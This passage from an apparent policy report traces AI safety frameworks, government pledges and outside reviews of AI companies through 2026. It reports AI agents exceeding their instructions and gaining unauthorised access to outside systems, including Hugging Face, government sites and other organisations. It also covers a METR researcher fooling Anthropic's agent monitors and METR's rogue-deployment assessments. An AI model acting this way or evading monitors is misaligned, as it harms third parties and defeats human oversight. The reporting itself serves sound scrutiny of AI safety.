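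The opposite view is that the institute changed its language to preserve its work. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". Biden had created the institute without a statute, which made it an obvious target for Trump, who had already revoked the executive order it served. It may have stayed open because it appeared useful to industry and national security.

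The record up to May 2026 mostly supports the second view. CAISI more than doubled the number of companies it had testing agreements with, whereas those agreements should have lapsed if the name change had ended the mission. The institute's research agreement with the data company Scale AI, signed in February 2025 under its original name, also survived both renamings. In October 2026 it produced a piece of safety research called DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), the government chose chemistry as the subject. Scale tested about 30 leading models and found that even those that identified a question as potentially dangerous usually answered it.

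However, some topics, including fairness, disappeared from the institute's agenda. Someone who valued the institute mainly for its work on discrimination would be right to say that it lost its mission, while someone mostly worried about weapons and cyberattacks would see far more continuity. Much of the disagreement about the renaming is probably about which risks the institute should have worked on.

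The later decline fits neither view well, because it did not coincide with a change of name. CAISI stopped publishing reports on particular models while it was still called CAISI. The second renaming barely changed its stated purpose. Slides from NIST (2025) described the centre as industry's main contact for "harnessing and securing the potential of commercial AI systems", and NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* gives almost the same description, with "SI" in place of "AI".

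The centre did not stop publishing altogether. On 24 November 2026 it released a draft guide to measuring how much help AI gives its users, and asked for comments by 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). NIST's website also lists new practices from the centre on handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI. The centre still tells the public how to test models but no longer publishes the results of its own tests of particular models, which is a serious loss for people who use them.

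Both institutes count as survivors by Lewis's definition, because neither changed its name, location and function all at once. That seems right for Britain, but for the United States it is better to record each activity separately. Testing before release expanded, guidance survived, work on fairness ended, and the publication of safety reports on particular models ended in 2026. If the White House does direct the centre informally, the centre has also lost some independence, although some people argue that closeness to the president could bring it more influence and money. Bills in Congress to establish the centre in law might protect its existence, but they would protect publication only if they required it.

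### What registers and organisation charts leave out

The Federal Register has no entry for 21 May 2026 because Trump signed nothing that day. A researcher who used only the Register would find the 30-day review that appeared in June but not the earlier 90-day version, and so would miss the most important change to the order. Counts of rollbacks based on signed texts leave out every safeguard that officials weakened before signing.

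The Register is also a poor guide to whether officials carry out an order after they publish it. The public record would look the same whether they had quietly stopped using the framework under Order 14409 or were using it every week with good results, because the order would still stand, the tests are classified, and the framework is unpublished. The order has formally been in effect since June, but without dated evidence of reviews, it is unknown whether it has lasted in practice.

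Organisation charts are also incomplete. They show CAISI as part of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. They don't show that CAISI was informally asked to report to the White House, which the public knows only because two former officials spoke to a reporter. The charts also don't show how many experts the centre has.

These records can also exaggerate losses. On 20 January 2025, agencies still had to follow M-24-10 and the institute still had its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, but the entry for that date makes it look as if federal work on AI safety stopped. Outsiders need the test results or the company's own account to learn whether a government test ever delayed a release or led a company to fix a model. Since August 2026, they have mostly had to rely on the company's account.

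## Successive versions of company safety frameworks

AI companies describe most fully how they test and limit their models in their safety frameworks. These began as voluntary commitments, but California and some other governments now require large developers to publish one. A company can still rewrite its framework whenever it likes, but it usually dates each version and keeps the old ones online, so anyone can check what changed.

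This section traces one provision at a time through the versions in order and marks it as kept, strengthened, weakened or dropped. Companies' own changelogs are the best place to start, partly because some secondary pages misnumber the versions, but changelogs can also mislead. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define the tests for each level of danger before it trained models at the level below. On its website, Anthropic (2026) describes version 2.1 of its policy, from March 2025, as adding a commitment to rethink its danger thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The longer changelog at the back of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that the company had also decided not to keep its 2023 promise, which the website does not mention.

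### Anthropic's promise to pause

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 19 September 2023, sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous organisms (Anthropic, 2023). Models at the time were at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack, or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and operate on its own. The policy set security measures for storing models at each level and further measures for releasing them.

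Anthropic's central promise was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to build them exceeded its ability to follow the safety procedures. The company defined scaling as making models more capable by any route, including better algorithms, so it could not avoid the promise by training more efficiently. Another line committed it to pause training before a model became too capable for the security measures in place. Without that line, "and/or" might have let it delay a release while it kept training. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, called the pause promise perhaps the policy's "most notable aspect".

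Anthropic's promise did not depend on what competitors did. A footnote on measuring risk said that Anthropic could not justify a dangerous model by pointing to other companies' dangerous models, because that reasoning could lead to a race to the bottom.

Anthropic reworded the promise over the next two years but kept it. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic dropped the promise in version 3.0, on 24 February 2026, after 889 days. The company doesn't seem to have ever paused because of it. The one time the policy called for a higher level of safeguards, in May 2025, Anthropic put them in place.

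### The narrower promise that replaced it

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separated the company's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The stricter safeguards are mostly in the recommendations, and Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Under version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has a "highly capable" model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. Anthropic must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the promise lapses if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make such an argument. Anthropic must then match or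 exceed those competitors' safety measures.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution to research plausibly doubles the pace of AI progress. In the policy's example of the second test, developers use three times as much computing power in a baseline year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a ninefold combined gain (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

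If Anthropic and a careless competitor were both about to build such a model, neither promise would apply, because Anthropic would have no clear lead and couldn't show that every competitor had strong safeguards. Under version 1.0, it would have had to stop until its own safeguards were ready. A promise to pause hurts a company most in a close race with a careless rival, which is probably also when the public would most want the promise. Anthropic has now written into its policy roughly the exception from the earlier example of time inconsistency, in which the company kept its promise unless a rival was close.

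Version 3.1 added a statement that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks appropriate. The company called this a clarification, which is fair, because it had always been free to pause. The old promise mattered because it required the company to pause in some circumstances.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for version 3.0 when announcing it. The policy itself stresses a collective action problem. If one developer pauses development to improve its safeguards and the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

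The company had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

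Anthropic also said that the US government had shifted its focus from safety to competitiveness, and that one company might be unable to achieve the safeguards for higher levels alone. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes its strongest security standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". Anthropic could have technically kept its promise by defining the higher levels so loosely that it would always comply, but it said this would have undermined the policy's intent.

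The last reason is the strongest, because a company that promises not to proceed without a safeguard nobody can build has promised to stop indefinitely, and few people would believe that promise. The collective action argument explains the change less well, because it was just as true in 2023, when Anthropic wrote its footnote rejecting competitors' behaviour as an excuse. The difference by 2026 was that models were closer to the thresholds. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the policy's threshold for automating AI research, but that it was becoming increasingly hard to be sure. It replaced the policy two weeks later.

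### Other changes to Anthropic's policy

| Provision | Early form | Later form | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause if safeguards lag | Regardless of competitors (1.0) | Only in two situations that depend on competitors (3.0 on) | Dropped, with a narrower replacement |
| Define tests for the next level early | Promised (1.0) | Gone by 2.1 | Dropped |
| Longest gap between full rounds of testing | Three months of improvements to a model (1.0) | Six months (2.0) | Weakened |
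| ASL-3 protection against theft by insiders | Excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for states (2.1) | Excludes all sophisticated insiders (2.2) | Weakened |
| Regular public reports on overall risk | None (1.0) | Every three to six months (3.0) | Added |
| Published safety goals with dates | None (1.0) | Required (3.0) | Added |
| Outside review of risk reports | Required in some cases (3.0) | Anthropic's trust can also demand one (3.2) | Added, then strengthened |
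| Staff access to unredacted risk reports | All staff with regular clearance (3.3) | At least 200 employees (3.4) | Weakened |

Companies sometimes weakened a provision just before it would have begun to constrain them. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from its ASL-3 security standard on 14 May 2025 and first applied the standard later that month. It explained that the dangers at that level came mostly from outsiders tricking a released model, or from the model itself, and much less from employees stealing it. That may well be right, but a company under pressure to launch would also have had a reason to make this change, and we can't tell from the text alone which reason explains it.

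In October 2024 Anthropic extended the deadline for each round of tests from three months to six. In the same update, it admitted that it had finished one round three days late, and said that the shorter cycle had pushed its teams to put the frequency of tests ahead of their quality.

### What Anthropic added

A risk report covers all the models Anthropic has released and some that it uses only internally. The company must use it to describe the dangers it looked for, the evidence, its safeguards and their weaknesses, and to explain why it thinks the benefits justify the remaining risk. If its case for going ahead relies heavily on competitors' models being just as dangerous, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must all approve the report. The Trust is a body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

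Anthropic must get an outside review when a report covers "highly capable" models and leaves out so much that a reader couldn't judge its conclusions. The reviewers see a nearly complete version, must have no financial interest in Anthropic, and can publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic decides whether a model is "highly capable", and it said in February 2026 that none of its models yet required a review. It has still invited some reviews, including one by the evaluation group METR. It also revised the definition of the threshold in versions 3.1 and 3.4. The definition is hard to write, but the threshold binds Anthropic only loosely if the company can change it as its models get close.

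The third addition, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, is a list of goals, many with target dates. Anthropic says the goals are "not hard commitments", but that it will grade its progress in public and try not to lower a goal merely because it can't meet it. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company set a goal in February to become as good at finding ways round its own safeguards, by 1 January 2027, as the hundreds of outsiders it offers rewards for doing so. It says it met this goal on 6 October, 87 days early, with an automated system, though it judged for itself how the system's results compared with the outsiders'. On 19 October it added a plan to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

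### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework on 18 December 2023. Under the framework, the company rated models as low, medium, high or critical risk in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and the ability to act autonomously. OpenAI would release a model only if its risk was medium or lower after safeguards, and keep developing one only if its risk was high or lower.

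OpenAI's second version, from 15 April 2025, has two levels. A model with "high" capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "critical" capability also needs them during development. This keeps most of the old structure. OpenAI strengthened the framework by tracking AI self-improvement as a separate danger. It stopped tracking persuasion as a danger after 484 days and said it would handle it through other policies, such as its rules for users. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out that the company had also narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for particular uses) without listing this among its changes.

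The second version also has a new clause on competitors. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It must first confirm that the risks have changed, say publicly that it is making an adjustment, and judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than many headlines suggested, and the duty to announce an adjustment is valuable. But OpenAI decides whether the conditions are met, and it would do so just after a rival had released a powerful product.

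Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024. It defines "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without extra safeguards. At first the company aimed to test its models each time the effective computing power behind them grew sixfold, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The second version, from 4 February 2025, includes recommended security levels and a section on models that deceive their developers. Google also said in that version that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. The third version, from 22 September 2025, covers harmful manipulation, a danger close to the one OpenAI had stopped tracking five months earlier. It also extends safety reviews to some large-scale uses of models inside the company.

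Google, then OpenAI, then Anthropic made important safeguards depend on their competitors, all within about thirteen months. Time inconsistency explains this better than a change of leader, because the same people promised less as competition grew and the dangerous capabilities came closer. None of the companies had changed its chief executive since publishing its framework, so the safeguards can't have weakened because a new leader inherited them.

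### Broken promises or learning

In a post on version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the company had broken promises that many people relied on when making important decisions. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he described flexibility as the new policy's basic design principle. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, replying to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that Anthropic employees had presented the old policy as an explicit commitment and invited others to hold the company to it.

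Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, defends the change in the post that drew this reply, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He argues that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might withdraw key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He concedes that people could easily get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast". GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, argues in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to leave in place a promise it won't keep, but that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies.

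The two sides often discuss different provisions. Anthropic's decision in version 2.0 to stop specifying its testing methods in advance is well described as learning, since better methods kept appearing. So are the repeated attempts to define automated research, and probably OpenAI's merging of its risk levels. The risk reports, the roadmap and outside review have made Anthropic more transparent, because outsiders can now read its reasoning and dispute it.

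Neither description fits the pause promise, whose removal was a rollback. Anthropic learned that the higher safeguards were harder than it had expected, but the promise was made for that situation. Transparency doesn't replace the promise either, because a company can disclose in a risk report that it is going ahead with a dangerous model, whereas the promise would have required it to stop. GovAI may still be right that the honest version is better than a promise Anthropic would have broken.

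Calling the promise "broken" is slightly unfair, though, because there is no clear public evidence that Anthropic trained or released a model while the promise forbade it. Anthropic withdrew the promise before keeping it required much sacrifice, and it did so openly and gave its reasons. That is probably little comfort to someone who took a job there because of the promise, but it has some value for judging reliability, because people who read the policy could at least tell that the protection had gone.

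At least ten months before Anthropic did so, Google and OpenAI had both made their safeguards depend on what competitors do. GovAI's worry about excuses therefore can't explain their changes, though it is reasonable for the future.

### The pauses of 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company alone would change who leads the field without giving the world the deliberation it needs, Quartz (2026) reported. It wanted several leading developers in several countries to stop together and check on each other. OpenAI said the same week that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). By the end of November both companies had paused some of their work without such an agreement.

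In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI halted some development. Heath reported on 18 August in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety. Anthropic also paused some training that summer after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its old job, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

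OpenAI's next pause lasted eleven days, from 20 September to 1 October. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, explains that a research model had gained limited internet access. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September and disclosed the same day that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, Associated Press). On 28 September it also delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The model had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and the company had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

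Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced several measures on 30 November, and some reports confused them. One measure was a six-week delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building the next model, which Gangwar (2026) reports correctly in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) instead describes a six-week delay to a release, although it also quotes Amodei saying that the release pause would last until certain safeguards improved.

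| Pause | What stopped | Stated reason | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 20 September | Training, evaluation and tool-using runs of its newest models | A research model gained limited internet access | Ended 1 October |
| Anthropic, releases | General release of new frontier models | Its classifiers, which detect and block misuse, weren't good enough for more capable models | When the classifiers improve |
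| Anthropic, internal use | Full use of one frontier model inside the company | More testing, and stronger monitoring and controls | Not announced |
| Anthropic, pretraining | Work on its next model, from November to January | Time to improve security and alignment | After at least six weeks, possibly longer |

Customers could still use existing products during the pauses. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers ran normally, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) in the Beijing business newspaper 北京商报. Anthropic's current models stayed available, according to Rojas's *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (2026). Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said that no particular incident had prompted its pretraining delay. Amodei gave a broader explanation, that safeguards had to keep up with the pace of development, as reported in Eadicicco's *Anthropic is pausing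 the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026).

Anthropic's release pause closely resembles what its old promise would have required, though the promise had been gone from its policy for nine months. The company held back models it could have launched because it found its safeguards below the standard it thought the models needed. This is good evidence that the people running Anthropic still care about the aim behind the promise, and some evidence that the text mattered less than its critics believed.

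It is weaker evidence that the public can rely on such pauses, because the company decides when a discretionary pause is needed and when to end it, and outsiders hear only about the pauses that happen. Under version 1.0, a critic who learned that a model had passed a danger threshold without the matching safeguards could have accused Anthropic of breaking its commitment. If Anthropic decides next year that a similar model doesn't need a pause, it may never have to disclose that it considered one.

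The autumn of 2026 was also an unusually easy time to pause. OpenAI and Anthropic were both holding back models, both chief executives were calling for a slowdown, and lawmakers were pressing the companies to act. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% at the opening after its announcement, though the announcement may not have caused the rise. Amodei describes the delays to releases and internal use as costly. Even so, these pauses are weak evidence of what either company would do if a careless competitor were about to overtake it.

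In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but asks for a law that would slow every company down. His proposal includes a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a developer uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. The gap between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much less Anthropic will promise alone than it would accept if its competitors had to do the same. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) is not much reassured. He grants that the company sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but says that at other times it doesn't.

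## Checks on whether companies kept their voluntary promises

A company can stop keeping a promise without changing its wording, so comparing versions of its safety framework doesn't reveal whether it follows the framework. Researchers have tried to find out by scoring companies on what they publish and, more recently, by getting permission to look inside them. Much of the scoring concerns joint pledges, which no company can rewrite alone.

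### Three joint pledges

The White House obtained the first joint pledge in July 2023 from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They made eight promises:

- have their own staff and outsiders test models for dangers
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect model weights
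- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-generated audio and images
- publish what their models can and can't do
- research risks to society
- use AI on problems such as climate change and cancer

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and a few others joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds in their framework. Each company sets its own thresholds, but the pledge made no exception for cases where competitors were careless. That is hard to reconcile with the clauses about competitors that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have since added to their frameworks.

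The newest pledge is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from breaking into other systems.
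2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord creates no legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. All six signatories except xAI had also made the 2023 promises. Microsoft and Amazon made those promises but are not signatories to the accord.

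### Scoring the 2023 promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the 2023 pledge. They divided its eight promises into 30 smaller ones, such as running an insider threat detection program, and gave a company one point for each one it had shown it was keeping. They counted only what the company itself had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on all 30 promises, and the whole team settled their disagreements.

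The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could use to run a model without its developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. The study reports two averages for this promise, 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results, but only 17% fits its other figures. The promise has three items, so the 16 companies could earn 48 points in total. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft earned two points each. Amazon and Google scored lower but above zero, so they must have earned one each, which makes the total 8 points, or about 17%.

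A company could score zero and still have kept its promise, because a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. Only the promise on public reporting committed companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to explain how they guard their model weights. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but they point out that at least one company had disclosed enough to earn each of the three points, so the others could probably have said more without helping thieves.

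Company replies to a journalist suggest that secrecy doesn't explain all the low scores. A year after the first seven companies signed, MIT Technology Review asked them what they had done, and six answered. According to Wang and colleagues, the resulting article found progress on testing, watermarking and safety research, but less evidence of progress on sharing information, letting outsiders report flaws and public reporting. Any unpublished work in these areas would have made the companies look good, so they had good reason to mention it.

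Other scores are probably too generous. Eight companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated audio and images even though they don't make audio or image models. Leaving out those 32 points lowers the overall average from 53% to about 50%. Every company also earned a point for reporting what its models can do, which companies tend to advertise anyway.

Vague promises are also easy to keep. The companies promised to work on "protecting children", and Meta earned that point by working with two child-protection organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some child abuse. The researchers gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company also did something that worked against it. That's defensible for such a loose promise, but a stricter team could have reached the opposite result from the same evidence. The two scorers initially agreed on 76%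 of the scores, compared with about 50% expected from coin flips.

Undisclosed work lowers the scores and loose wording raises them, so 53% shouldn't be read as the share of promises that companies kept. The ranking is a little more informative. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that publishes advice on safety practices, took the top six places and averaged 74%, against 41% for the rest. But they include some of the largest technology companies, which can afford to document their work, so part of the gap may reflect better documentation.

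### Grading companies more broadly

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent conduct, up to 3 June 2026. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, collected evidence on nine companies and gave it to seven outside experts, who graded the companies in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The institute then averaged the grades on a scale where an A is worth 4.0.

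| Company | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score | Returned the institute's survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D- | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | 0.33 | No |

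The five companies that returned the survey have the five highest scores. Answering the survey counts in a company's favour and lets it describe unpublished work, though the companies that answer may well also be more careful. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it didn't return the survey, so it's hard to tell how much of the drop was due to worse conduct and how much to less disclosure. The institute warns that it can't verify what companies report and has to assume their official reports are truthful.

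The index also grades companies on things they never promised. One of its 37 indicators is whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it is safe. The experts also decide for themselves how much weight to give each indicator within an area. The overall grades are therefore better evidence of what these experts think of a company than of whether it keeps its promises.

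The findings on particular promises are more useful for judging reliability. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have each weakened or dropped a pledge to pause if their models become too dangerous. All four also once banned military uses of their AI, then gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the index that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had a durable replacement.

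The index also gives a partial count for the Seoul pledge, which seven of the nine companies signed. By June 2026, sixteen months after the deadline, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published frameworks. Z.ai, a Chinese company that signed under its earlier name, Zhipu, had not. The institute was still urging Mistral, a French company, to publish a full one. So at least one of the seven, and arguably two, had not kept the promise to publish a framework, which is the easiest part of the pledge to check.

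Publishing a framework doesn't show that a company follows it. In xAI's case, the institute found no procedure linking a crossed danger threshold to a decision about releasing the model, which made the thresholds "effectively non-binding".

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, who works on AI policy, listed Anthropic's dropped pause promise among the company's failings. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Amodei responded that the change was necessary for flexibility. He also argued that Calvin's list was far outweighed by things Anthropic had done for safety that hurt its business, such as supporting a California safety law, blocking many biology requests and delaying the release of its Mythos model. Amodei is right that a scorecard of promises misses such actions when nobody had promised them, but they don't show whether Anthropic will keep its next promise once that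 becomes inconvenient.

### Reviews from inside

The evaluation group METR, which has access to information that companies don't publish, studied how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use AI agents internally. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment but couldn't hide a large one from an active investigation.

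One of METR's researchers also spent weeks inside Anthropic testing the software that monitors the company's AI agents for severe misbehaviour. The researcher played the part of a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). METR thinks a current model would find this much harder, because monitors that also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming would have caught the researcher almost immediately. A score based on public documents could have credited Anthropic with having monitors, but couldn't have shown how well they worked.

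METR had much less access for its October 2026 review. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of a report that Anthropic had written about itself. They assessed its claim that, as of July 2026, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, that is, by pursuing aims their developers didn't intend. Anthropic argues in its *Risk Report* (2026), among other things, that the models are unlikely to be hiding strong abilities, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that the company would probably limit the harm from some other kinds of misalignment.

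The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also couldn't confirm that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or remove parts of it, but removed nothing.

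Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The omission made Anthropic look better, although the usual worry about scoring companies on public evidence is that secrecy makes them look worse than they are.

METR had far more access for two reports it published on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by July. A safeguard that starts at a threshold depends on someone noticing that a model has reached it, so even a small disagreement about how capable a model is can matter a lot.

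In the companion report, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted evidence. Greater access gave METR a better basis for its judgement, but readers have to trust METR because they can't check much of the evidence themselves.

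Preparing for an outside check can also uncover failures. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while gathering records for METR, it noticed some that the search had missed, and in these it found a fourth incident, from January (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The company then searched about 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. Its July disclosure may have been sincere, but any score based on it would have missed the fourth incident.

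Some critics doubt that METR can hold Anthropic to its word. In September 2026 Amodei promised to give outside evaluators such as METR lasting access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, replies that METR has too few staff and isn't really independent. Some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those people. METR discloses these ties, and they don't seem to have silenced it, since its October review was unflattering. Gyges's objection about authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic can withdraw METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator.

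Even a fully independent auditor would face the problem described in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). Companies rarely make standardised safety claims that someone could clearly prove or disprove, and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system would try to escape human control. An auditor can confirm that a company ran a test it had promised to run, but nobody can yet say very confidently whether passing that test means the model is safe.

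### After Biden left office

Wang and colleagues note that the companies' 2023 promises stayed in place after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The companies had made the promises themselves, so there was little for Trump to revoke. But the officials who had obtained the promises were no longer paying attention to them. Biden's White House had said it would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities, but it never set up a way to monitor compliance, so no monitoring body remained to continue the work.

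Wang and colleagues stopped collecting evidence 20 days before Biden left office, so their scores can't show whether companies behaved differently afterwards. Later evidence suggests that the leading companies kept doing much of what they had promised. They still publish reports on their models, and more of them have agreed to let the government test models before release than had under Biden. But they may have continued partly because customers expected it or because new laws were coming.

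It is unclear whether the 2023 promises are still in force, because the companies meant them to lapse once regulations replaced them, and California's law now covers some of the same subjects. A company could plausibly argue that its promises have partly lapsed, and nobody is responsible for deciding whether it is right.

The 2026 accord will probably also formally remain in place after Trump leaves office, because a successor would gain little by cancelling promises that place no burden on the government. It improves on the 2023 pledge by calling for outside auditors. However, the auditors report to a committee of the company's board, and the public may not learn what they found unless the company publishes it.

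The accord is too new to judge by results, but xAI is a good company to watch. In June 2026, before the accord, the Future of Life Institute found no evidence that xAI had a meaningful safety team. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had much of what the accord asks for in place internally, and would probably have kept it without the accord. If xAI now sets up a team to check its safety controls and brings in an independent auditor, that would be much better evidence that the accord changed what companies do.

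## Bills and laws stopped, delayed or rewritten before they applied

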